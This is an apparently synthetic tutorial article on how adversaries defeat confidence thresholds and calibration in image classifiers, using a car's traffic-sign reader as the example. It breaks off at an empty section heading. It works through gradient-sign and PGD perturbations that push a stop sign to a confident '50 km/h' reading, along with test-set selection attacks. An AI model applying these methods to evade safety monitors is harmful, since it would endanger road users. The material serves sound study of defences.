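# Adversarial manipulation of classifier confidence and calibration

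## What a classifier's confidence means and how safety mechanisms use it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into animals, scans into healthy and diseased, or road signs into "stop", "give way" and the rest. Many classifiers are neural networks, which usually return a number with each answer. This number is called the classifier's confidence, and people read it as the probability that the answer is right. Engineers build systems that act on the answer when the confidence is high and do something more cautious when it is low. This works only if the confidence reflects the actual probability that the answer is right. Someone who can choose or alter the inputs may be able to get a wrong answer past the check with a high confidence, or make the confidences unreliable without changing any of the answers.

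Take a car with a camera and a traffic-sign classifier. If the classifier returns "stop" with confidence 0.95 or more, the car acts on it. Below 0.95, the confidence threshold, the car ignores the answer and goes to its fallback, which here means slowing down and alerting the driver. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, built something close to this in simulation, for a convoy of vehicles and 43 classes of German road sign. When their monitor flags a sign reading as unreliable, the vehicle drops to a plainer cruise-control mode. (Their trigger is a statistical test of whether the image resembles the training data. The car here uses the classifier's own confidence, which is simpler and very common.)

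### From logits to confidence

The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest $p_k$ is the predicted label, and that largest value is the confidence.

Suppose there are three classes, and a photograph of a stop sign gives logits of 5 for "stop", 1 for "give way" and 0 for "50 km/h". The exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so the confidence in "stop" is 148.4/152.1, or 0.976, and the car acts. If the "stop" logit falls from 5 to 3, it is still the largest by a wide margin, but the confidence drops to 0.84 and the car goes to its fallback. The label depends only on which logit is largest, while the confidence depends on how far ahead that logit is, so the confidence can change a lot without changing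 the label.

The formula turns any logits into positive numbers that sum to one, so it doesn't guarantee that 0.976 is the probability of being right. Training moves the numbers towards real frequencies, but it can also make the network overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence in them.

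There are other ways to compute a confidence score, such as averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks, and some have a stronger theoretical basis than the softmax maximum. However, when Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared scores from four research fields in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, the plain softmax maximum performed best overall across ordinary test images and several kinds of shifted ones.

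### What the threshold buys

*SelectiveNet* (2019) traces the idea of letting a classifier abstain to a 1957 paper by Chow. What the system does then depends on the application. Guo and colleagues suggest that a car should rely on its other sensors and that a diagnostic system should refer the patient to a doctor. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, suggest that a car stop at the side of the road.

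Two numbers describe how well such an arrangement performs at a given threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system acts. Selective risk is the error rate among those inputs:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\#\{\text{confidence} \ge \tau\}}{n}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\#\{\text{wrong and confidence} \ge \tau\}}{\#\{\text{confidence} \ge \tau\}}$$

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) notes that a monitor that always triggers the fallback is perfectly safe. But such a monitor would be useless in a car, because the car would never use its classifier.

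On ordinary images, declining low-confidence inputs can greatly reduce the error rate for a modest loss of coverage. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, give the example of a network that is right on about 95% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. If it declines the 20% of images on which its confidence is lowest, its error rate on the rest is about 0.5%. Coverage multiplied by selective risk gives the share of all inputs that are both wrong and accepted, here about 0.4%. Each of these is a confident misclassification, a wrong answer with confidence above the threshold, so it doesn't trigger the fallback.

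*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a procedure for choosing the confidence threshold based on the error rate the user will tolerate. The procedure sorts a set of labelled images by confidence, then runs a binary search for the threshold that accepts the most images while keeping an upper bound on the true error rate under the target. At each candidate threshold, it computes this bound from the number of errors among the accepted images. With about 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a target of 1% and a permitted 0.1% chance that the bound fails, the resulting classifier accepted 78.6% of a fresh test set and got 0.92% of those wrong. The proof of the bound assumes that future images come from the same source as the labelled ones.

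A hazard analysis is a systematic search for how a system's deviations can lead to harm, and for safeguards against them. A confidence threshold is one such safeguard. It is meant to turn a wrong answer into a missing answer, which the rest of the system can handle. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023) calls a missing answer an omission.

### Calibration and how to measure it

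Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy. Of 100 answers at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. In symbols,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The probability is taken over a population of inputs, so calibration depends on both the classifier and the images it receives. Every accepted answer has confidence of at least 0.95, so if the car's classifier were perfectly calibrated, at least 95% of accepted answers would be right on average, and the selective risk would be at most 5%.

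Nobody can check the condition exactly. Confidence varies continuously, and a finite test set will hardly ever contain two answers at precisely 0.8137. The usual remedy is to sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. A plot of accuracy against confidence, bin by bin, is a reliability diagram. A perfectly calibrated classifier lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one lies below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

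$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is their accuracy and $\text{conf}$ their average confidence.

Let the car read ten signs. On five of them the confidence is 0.40, and three of those answers are right. On the other five it is 0.96, and four are right. With two bins, split at 0.5, the low bin has accuracy 0.6 against confidence 0.40, and the high bin has accuracy 0.8 against confidence 0.96. So

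$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.6 - 0.40| + \tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.8 - 0.96| = 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18.$$

With only one bin, the ECE would have been 0.02, the difference between the overall accuracy of 0.70 and the average confidence of 0.68. The classifier is underconfident on some signs and overconfident on others, and these errors cancel when a coarse bin combines them. An ECE therefore means little unless the reader knows how the predictions were binned.

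The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (The original version sums over all the classes. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, use this simpler one, which looks only at the predicted label.) For the ten signs,

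$$\frac{3(0.60)^2 + 2(0.40)^2 + 4(0.04)^2 + 1(0.96)^2}{10} = \frac{2.328}{10} \approx 0.233.$$

The wrong answer at 0.96 confidence accounts for two fifths of the total. It is also the only mistake the car acts on. With a threshold of 0.95, the car acts on five of the ten signs and gets one of those five wrong, so coverage is 0.5 and selective risk is 0.2.

A widely cited paper by Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 had become more accurate than their predecessors but also badly overconfident. This is no longer a safe generalisation. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which two later designs, MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer, were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

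### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Being well calibrated is different from being trustworthy. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that is always right but always returns confidence 0.8, which makes it perfectly accurate but miscalibrated. For a threshold, it also matters whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, a property called ranking.

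A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still fail completely at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. Suppose it returns confidence 0.70 for every sign and is right on seven out of ten. Its ECE is zero, but because every answer has the same confidence, no threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones, and the car must act on all of them or none. The reverse is also possible. A classifier that gives 0.52 to each of its seven right answers and 0.51 to each of its three wrong ones is poorly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.515 catches every mistake.

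| Ten predictions, seven right | ECE (two bins) | Brier score | Part due to miscalibration | Remainder | Best a threshold can do, short of rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.40 (three right), five at 0.96 (four right) | 0.18 | 0.233 | 0.033 | 0.200 | 20% wrong at coverage 0.5 |
| All at 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.210 | 30% wrong at coverage 1 |
| Right answers at 0.52, wrong ones at 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0 | None wrong at coverage 0.7 |

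The table splits the Brier score into two standard parts. The first is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over the answers. The second measures how much right and wrong answers are mixed together at the same confidence. Of the three classifiers, the one with the best Brier score has confidence that is useless to the car, while the one with the worst score would let the car avoid every error. The first and third classifiers have nearly the same ECE and Brier score but behave quite differently when a threshold is applied to their confidence.

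Jaeger and colleagues argue that a safety mechanism often doesn't need calibration. If engineers choose the cut-off on labelled data, so that for example at most 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, then only the ranking of answers by confidence matters, not the values themselves. This seems right for cut-offs chosen that way, but an engineer who sets the cut-off at 0.95 because they expect it to mean one error in twenty needs the classifier to be calibrated.

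Improving calibration after training does little for the ranking of answers by confidence. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one constant. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) applied it to three networks. The ECE improved each time, but the distance from an ideal ordering, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one, hardly changed. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most, because averaging can reorder the answers.

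A classifier can be calibrated and accurate without giving the true probability for each input, which is the main point of *Beyond calibration* (2022). Suppose that of all the signs the car reads at confidence 0.95, 90% are in plain view and the classifier gets all of them right, while the other 10% are half hidden by branches and it gets half of them right. Its accuracy across these signs is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, so it is perfectly calibrated at that confidence, but it has only a 50% chance of reading a half-hidden sign correctly.

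### The attacker

An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen or altered because they want the classifier to misbehave. In most of the research the attacker starts from an ordinary image $x$ and adds a small change $\delta$, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ caps the size of $\delta$. "Size" needs a definition, and two are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

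The L-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, while the L2 norm combines all the changes into a straight-line distance. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which Emde and colleagues use. It lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in a standard image file, which is hard to see. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and if all of them move by the full 8/255, the L2 size of the change is about 1.74. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 could instead turn one pixel from black to white and leave the rest alone. A defence that holds under one norm may therefore not hold under the other, and a budget is meaningful only when its norm is given.

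The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the confidence. With black-box access, in the strict sense that Galil and El-Yaniv use, the attacker knows only the labels the model predicts for submitted inputs, but can still develop an alteration on other networks and hope that it works on this one. An attacker who also sees the confidences has a level of access between these two.

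A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, can change and wants. For the car, one threat model is a person who has extracted the network from an identical vehicle, can shift every pixel value of the camera image by up to 8/255, and wants the network to classify a stop sign as "50 km/h" with a confidence of at least 0.95. In another, the same person only wants to lower the confidence of correct readings below 0.95, so that the car keeps slowing down unnecessarily.

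## Why calibration does not cover inputs an attacker chooses

Calibration is a property of a classifier on a particular distribution of inputs, $D$. It implies nothing about inputs from another distribution, or about any single input. Suppose the car reads a particular stop sign as "50 km/h" with confidence 0.96. A calibrated classifier is right on 96% of the answers it gives at that confidence, and this reading is among the other 4%. The classifier can be perfectly calibrated on $D$ and still misread that sign every time the car drives past.

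The same is true of inputs that somebody has selected. The classifier described earlier is right on 95% of the signs it reads at confidence 0.95, but on only half of those behind branches. Anyone who could ensure that the car met only half-hidden signs would cut the classifier's accuracy at that confidence to 50% without altering the classifier or the signs. *Online Multivalid Learning* (2021) describes this as a weakness of marginal guarantees, which hold on average over a whole population.

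### Shift, selection and alteration

Inputs can depart from $D$ without anyone intending it. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of a system trained before 2019 to spot abnormal lung scans, whose training data therefore included no COVID-19 cases. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, built a large benchmark to measure how such natural shift affects accuracy and calibration. Natural shift can do a lot of damage, but it isn't aimed at the classifier's mistakes. Engineers can also measure calibration again under the new conditions, for example by photographing road signs in the snow and labeling the pictures.

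An attacker who selects inputs aims at the classifier's mistakes, using only ordinary, unaltered images that it gets wrong with high confidence. The CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier, which declines its least confident 20% of images, still accepts and misclassifies about 0.4% of all images, or roughly 40 in a test set of 10,000. The attacker needs only one of these because, as Goldwasser and colleagues write, an adversary "can simply repeat any single erroneous example they can find". If the attacker submits only copies of that image, the classifier accepts and misclassifies every one, while its calibration on $D$ stays the same.

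*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes the simplest attack, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits an ordinary input unchanged and hopes the model misclassifies it. Every defence the paper surveyed was vulnerable to this attack because every one made some errors on its test set. Many of those defences increased the test error, which made the attack easier. Even a very low error rate may not help much against a stronger attacker. The paper describes an earlier experiment on synthetic data in which an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose test error was below $10^{-8}$.

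In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) selected inputs on a large scale. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a common network called ResNet-50. For their first dataset, ImageNet-A, they downloaded photographs of ImageNet classes and removed those that ResNet-50 classified correctly, along with any whose true class got more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed this filter, and after further sorting the researchers kept 80 clear ones. They estimate that people classify about 90% of the finished dataset correctly. DenseNet-121, a network not used in the selection, gets about 2% right.

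Their other dataset, ImageNet-O, is closer to the car's problem because they selected its photographs for high confidence. Each shows something outside the 1,000 classes that ResNet-50 nevertheless labeled confidently. Any label is wrong, so a useful confidence score would be low. The researchers scored how well confidence separates these photographs from ordinary ones, on a scale where guessing gets about 16.7% and perfect separation gets 100%. DenseNet-121 scored 16.1%, and the best network tested, a Vision Transformer, scored 24.8%. Larger networks generally did better, so current ones would probably score higher. Still, keeping a network secret is not a reliable defense, because an attacker can select confident mistakes on one network and use them against another.

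Something similar happens by accident when people build hard tests. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) built a set of expert-level questions for language models and tried to filter out those that existing models could answer. It then asked each model for an answer and a confidence, and found low accuracy and high calibration error in all of them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts the calibration error above 70% for most models. When questions are chosen because models fail them, a model that stays as confident as usual will look badly calibrated, however well calibrated it is elsewhere. Some of the measured error may also come from flaws in the test, since *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised the problem or the official answer of some items.

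An attacker who alters inputs can compute a change that causes a mistake instead of having to find an existing one. The altered image may practically never occur under $D$, so even perfect knowledge of $D$ would not cover it.

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that an attacker can repeat an error against any method that fixes in advance what it will reject, such as a confidence threshold. Their algorithm, Rejectron, instead decides what to reject after receiving a whole batch of unlabelled inputs. It searches for classifiers that agree with the trained one on the training data but disagree with it on many inputs in the batch, and it rejects the inputs on which they disagree. Using a batch helps because a thousand copies of one odd image stand out as a group, even though each copy looks normal alone.

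With high probability, the algorithm keeps the sum of its error rate on the new inputs and its rejection rate on clean ones below a bound that shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules under consideration can label in every possible way. The main version of this guarantee assumes that the true labelling rule is among those considered. A website that hosts images could run the algorithm on each day's batch, but a car can't wait for a batch because it has to act on each sign as it appears.

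### What a small attacked share does

An attacker will usually supply only a small part of what a classifier sees. Let $\alpha$ be that share. On clean inputs, let $a$ be the fraction the system accepts and $e$ the error rate among those. Let $s$ be the fraction of attacked inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, and assume that it rejects the rest. Out of all inputs, $(1-\alpha)a$ are then clean and accepted, and $(1-\alpha)ae$ of all inputs are clean, accepted and wrong. The attacker adds $\alpha s$ to both amounts. The error rate among accepted inputs is therefore

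$$\frac{(1-\alpha)ae + \alpha s}{(1-\alpha)a + \alpha s}.$$

If $a = 0.9$, $e = 0.1\%$ and $s = 0.8$, and 100 of the 100,000 signs the car reads come from an attacker ($\alpha = 0.1\%$), the car accepts about 89,910 clean signs and gets about 90 of them wrong. It also accepts 80 attacked signs, all wrong. The total is 170 errors among 89,990 accepted signs, or 0.19%, nearly double the clean rate. With 1,000 attacked signs, the error rate is 0.99%, about ten times the clean rate. For small $\alpha$, the formula is close to $e + \alpha s/a$, so once $\alpha$ is well above $e$, the attacker's share of signs affects the error rate more than the classifier's clean error rate does.

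These are averages over everything the car reads, and an attacker can choose where the errors fall. If someone tampers with one stop sign, $\alpha$ is tiny over a year of driving by a whole fleet, but among readings of that sign it is 1, and 80% of those readings are confident mistakes.

A test set can't be used to measure the $\alpha$ in the formula, because nobody attacked its images. $\alpha$ is zero there by construction, and adding more test images of the same kind won't change that. Logs from the road are not much better, because a confident misclassification doesn't trigger the fallback, so it leaves no record of a problem unless somebody checks the label afterwards.

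Even a correct count of past attacks would be a poor guide to future ones, because $\alpha$ depends on what people decide to do, and they may attack more once the system is worth attacking or a method becomes public. Gilmer and colleagues note that it also matters who moves first. If the attacker's method doesn't depend on the defender's model, it produces a fixed distribution of inputs that the defender can sample and train on. If the method does depend on the model, the attacks change when the model does, so there is no fixed distribution to sample.

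What an engineer can do is turn the question round and ask how large $\alpha$ would have to be before it mattered. Setting the error rate equal to a tolerable value $r$ and solving gives

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = \frac{a(r-e)}{s(1-r)}.$$

With the numbers above, the car's error rate stays within 1% if attackers supply no more than about 1.0% of its inputs, and within 5% if they supply no more than about 5.5%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison between an undefended network and a defended one that is less accurate on ordinary images. The defended network is the better choice only if an attacker of the assumed type is present at least 7.1% of the time. Calculations like these show what someone would have to assume about attackers, but provide no evidence for that assumption.

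### Calibration against an adversary is possible

A well-known theorem seems to contradict this. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a weather forecaster can guarantee calibrated forecasts even if an opponent who remembers every past forecast chooses the weather. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that journals kept rejecting the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

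The suspicion was reasonable, because the result is false for forecasters who don't randomise. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) recounts Oakes' earlier proof that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated on every sequence. An opponent who can work out tomorrow's forecast makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast below 50% is too low and every other forecast is too high. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this by drawing each forecast at random. The opponent may know the probabilities of the draw but has to choose the weather without knowing which forecast was drawn.

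Hart gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game over $T$ days. Each day the opponent picks rain or no rain, and the forecaster picks one of $N$ evenly spaced probabilities. The forecaster's final score is the average gap between forecast and rain frequency, which is the ECE with one bin per forecast value.

Suppose first that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, which may involve chance. Each day the forecaster can then announce the true probability of rain, rounded to the nearest allowed value. Rounding adds at most $1/(2N)$ to the calibration error. Chance differences between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities add at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{N/T}$ on average, which is also $1/(2N)$ when $T = N^3$. So the expected calibration error is at most $1/N$.

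The forecaster doesn't know the opponent's strategy, but von Neumann's minimax theorem applies because the game has finitely many moves and both players may randomise. The theorem guarantees that if a player has a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies, the player also has one strategy that is equally good against all of them. The forecaster therefore has a randomised rule that keeps the expected error to at most $1/N$ after $N^3$ days, whatever the opponent does.

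In the car's case, the event "it rains" becomes "the classifier's answer is right", and the forecast becomes the confidence. The theorem then shows that some procedure can issue calibrated confidences even if an attacker chooses every sign. I don't think this makes the threshold reliable, though, for several reasons.

Oakes's argument applies to an ordinary trained network because the network returns the same confidence each time it is given the same image. An attacker with white-box access can therefore compute that confidence in advance and submit only images that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

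The guaranteed procedure also needs feedback after each forecast on whether it rained. A car that misreads a stop sign as a 50 km/h speed limit gets no such feedback unless a person or another sensor provides it, and the correction may come after the car has driven through the junction.

Even with perfect feedback, the guarantee is only a long-run average. An expected error of 1% takes $100^3$, or a million, readings and allows a total gap of 10,000 between confidence and correctness over them. With $\alpha = 0.1\%$, the attacker supplies 1,000 of the million signs, and all of them could be wrong at confidence 0.99 without breaking the guarantee. Better procedures can't do much about this, because according to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), the best achievable total gap is known to lie between about $T^{0.544}$ and slightly less than $T^{2/3}$. Leaving constants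 aside, the lower figure is about 1,800 for a million readings, which is still more than the attacker's 1,000 signs.

A classifier can also stay calibrated simply by making its confidences less informative, like the one that returned 0.70 for every sign. If half of the car's inputs came from an attacker and the procedure couldn't distinguish them from the rest, its calibrated confidences would drop to around one half and the car would use its fallback at every sign.

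Some newer work counts individual mistakes, which gives a guarantee better suited to a safety mechanism. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduces a model in which an adversary injects any number of chosen inputs into a clean stream. The learner may abstain, and abstaining counts as an error only on clean inputs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the clean distribution is known, the learner can make at most $d\log(1+T)/\log(4/3)$ mistakes over $T$ rounds, with no more than two clean abstentions on average. If the distribution is unknown and the adversary fixes the injected inputs in advance, the balanced rate for both kinds of error is about $\sqrt{dT}$.

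For a simple rule with $d = 10$ and a million inputs, the bound for a known distribution is about 480 mistakes, even though the adversary may have injected nearly all of the inputs. But the proof assumes that the true rule is fixed and comes from a class with finite $d$, and that the learner sees the true label after each round. Blanchard and colleagues also treat the case in which the learner sees no label when it abstains. Neural networks have a large $d$ because they are very flexible. With $d = 50{,}000$, the same bound would allow 2.4 million mistakes in a million rounds.

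### Calibration on many groups at once

Calibration can be too weak because it averages over everybody, and one remedy is to require it separately for many groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) calls this multicalibration. The motivation was discrimination. A lender could assign every member of a community the community's average chance of repaying, which is perfectly calibrated for the community but unfair to its reliable members. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated, within a stated tolerance, on each one. The groups may overlap and be very numerous, but somebody has to choose the collection beforehand, and membership has to be computable from the input.

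This would help with the signs behind branches. If "half hidden" is one of the groups, the classifier has to give those signs about 0.5 instead of 0.95, and the threshold sends them to the fallback. This would also give some protection against natural shift. If "in plain view" is a group too, and the branches grow until 60% of signs are half hidden, the confidences stay calibrated as long as the signs within each group look as they did before.

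The protection does not extend to arbitrarily small groups. In the algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose, the number of labelled examples needed grows as $\gamma^{-3/2}$, where $\gamma$ is the share of the population in the smallest group. Covering groups of 0.1% instead of 10% takes 1,000 times as many examples. Covering every possible group is infeasible because it would amount to perfect prediction. Altered images may have no share of the population, so the protection may not cover them.

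The more serious difficulty is that the car can't recognise the attacker's group. In an example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city 20%. It rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The mayor of the rainier city complains that her sunny days were as sunny as anyone's, so the forecasts for them were too gloomy. But nobody could have known beforehand which days would be sunny, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect accuracy on a group that can only be identified afterwards. The car likewise can't identify in advance the signs that its classifier will get confidently wrong, but the attacker can, because they know what each sign really is and can run the same network to see its answer.

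Multicalibration also has a version for sequences that an adversary chooses, which needs feedback just as Foster and Vohra's theorem does. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that this online version is strictly harder than plain calibration when the groups may depend on the predictions. In that case, the lowest achievable total error over $T$ readings is of order $T^{2/3}$, or about 10,000 in a million readings if constants are ignored. A guarantee of that size would allow the car to get all 1,000 of the attacker's signs wrong, even if somebody could name them as a group.

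## Inputs that make a classifier wrong and confident

An attacker can start with an image of a sign that the classifier labels correctly and alter it so that the classifier mislabels it. The change can be too small for a person to notice, and the classifier can be more confident in the wrong label than it was in the right one.

### How small changes add up

The effect already appears in a very simple classifier, one with two classes and a single logit. It multiplies each pixel value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

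$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad P(\text{stop}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A positive logit gives the label "stop" and a negative one gives "50 km/h". (This is the softmax for two classes with the second logit fixed at zero.)

Suppose an attacker can change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$. To lower the logit as much as possible, they darken each pixel with a positive weight and brighten each pixel with a negative one. Changing pixel $i$ lowers the logit by $\epsilon|w_i|$, so changing all the pixels lowers it by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$.

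Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels and the mean absolute weight is 0.05, so that $\sum_i|w_i| = 500$. On the original image the logit is 2, which gives "stop" a confidence of 0.88. The logit is that small because its positive and negative terms nearly cancel, whereas the attacker's changes all lower it. The label flips at $\epsilon = 2/500 = 0.004$, which is about one of the 255 steps in an image file. For "50 km/h" to pass a confidence threshold of 0.95, the logit must fall by 4.94 to $-\ln(0.95/0.05) = -2.94$, which requires an $\epsilon$ of about 0.0099.

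| Change per pixel | Steps out of 255 | Logit | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | stop | 0.88 |
| 0.004 | 1.0 | 0 | tie | 0.50 |
| 0.0099 | 2.5 | −2.9 | 50 km/h | 0.95 |
| 0.0178 | 4.5 | −6.9 | 50 km/h | 0.999 |
| 0.0314 | 8 | −13.7 | 50 km/h | 0.999999 |

The threshold makes the attacker use a change about 2.5 times as large, but it doesn't stop the attack. The larger change is still well within the usual budget of 8/255.

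In this example the car would not have acted on the original image, because 0.88 is below its threshold. The threshold helps even less for signs that the car would have acted on. Let $t = \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$ be the logit that corresponds to a threshold $\tau$. An attacker must lower the logit by $z$ to flip the label, and by $z + t$ to flip it and pass the threshold, so the threshold multiplies the necessary change by $1 + t/z$. The car acts on the original image only if $z \ge t$, so this factor is at most 2, whatever the threshold. A stricter threshold requires a larger absolute change, but $t$ grows slowly, from 2.9 at a threshold of 0.95 to 6.9 at 0.999, and the car has to decline more clean signs.

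The attacker needs a larger $\epsilon$ when the image has fewer pixels. With 100 pixels and the same mean weight, $\sum_i|w_i|$ is 5, and the label flips at $\epsilon = 0.4$, a change anyone would see. The direction of the changes also matters. If every weight has size 0.05 and each of the 10,000 pixels moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, the typical change in the logit is $5\epsilon$, a hundredth of the change when the attacker chooses each pixel's direction. A classifier can therefore do well on images with random noise and still fail on images with much smaller, chosen changes.

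In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that deep networks are vulnerable because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Researchers had previously suspected that the networks were vulnerable because they were so non-linear. As evidence, the paper showed that a plain linear classifier has the same weakness. The classifier separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and a change of 0.25 per pixel raised that to 99%.

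Whether the linear explanation also holds for deep networks is open to dispute. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and found that an original image and its altered version usually lie in different pieces. The network was also less linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The findings do rule out a single constant slope between the two images, but an attack needs only that the small contributions keep acting in roughly the same direction from one piece to the next. The success of one-step attacks suggests that they often do.

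### Crossing the boundary and going past it

In a deep network, no fixed weight tells the attacker which way to move each pixel. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss instead. The usual loss is $J = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the true label $y$, and its gradient describes how a small change in each pixel would affect it. The gradient-sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

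$$\delta = \epsilon \,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x, y)\bigr)$$

For the linear classifier above, this gives exactly the change worked out by hand. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it made a 2014 CIFAR-10 network get 87% of the altered images wrong and give the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, a network for handwritten digits from the same year got 89% wrong at an average confidence of 97.6%. An $\epsilon$ of 0.25 is large, but people can still read the digits because the originals are almost purely black and white.

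One step is crude, because the gradient changes as the image does. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, give the update as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Bigl(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the edge of the budget.

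Gradient-sign attacks and PGD both try to do as much damage as possible within a budget. Other attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, set the two objectives side by side:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} J(x+\delta, y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\delta \|\delta\| \ \text{ such that the label of } x+\delta \text{ differs from that of } x.$$

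An attack with the second objective stops at the decision boundary, where the label changes. The two largest logits are equal there, so neither label can have a probability above 0.5. In the linear example, the attack would stop just past $\epsilon = 0.004$ with confidence of about 0.5, and the car would switch to its fallback. If an engineer tested the threshold only against attacks of this kind, it would catch every mistake, but the same attacker could defeat it by increasing $\epsilon$ to 0.0099.

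*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) calls a classifier "unreliable" if its accuracy and confidence are both low under attack, and "misleading" if its accuracy is low but its confidence is high. It ranks misleading classifiers as the worst. An unreliable classifier can make a self-driving car slow down unnecessarily, while a misleading one can make it drive through a stop sign.

Maximising the loss usually gives high confidence, but not always, because the loss depends only on the probability of the true label. Suppose that after an attack on a stop sign the logit for "stop" is 0 and the logits for "give way" and "50 km/h" are both 5. The loss is 5.7, but the two wrong labels split nearly all of the probability, so the confidence is only 0.498. If the logit for "give way" is 0 instead, the loss falls to 5.0 but the confidence in "50 km/h" is 0.987. The margin, the gap between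 the highest wrong logit and the true one, is 5 in both cases. Attackers who want to pass a confidence threshold can avoid the split by maximising the probability of a single wrong label. Low confidence under a standard loss-maximising attack is therefore weak evidence that the threshold will stop such attackers.

### Inputs that belong to no class

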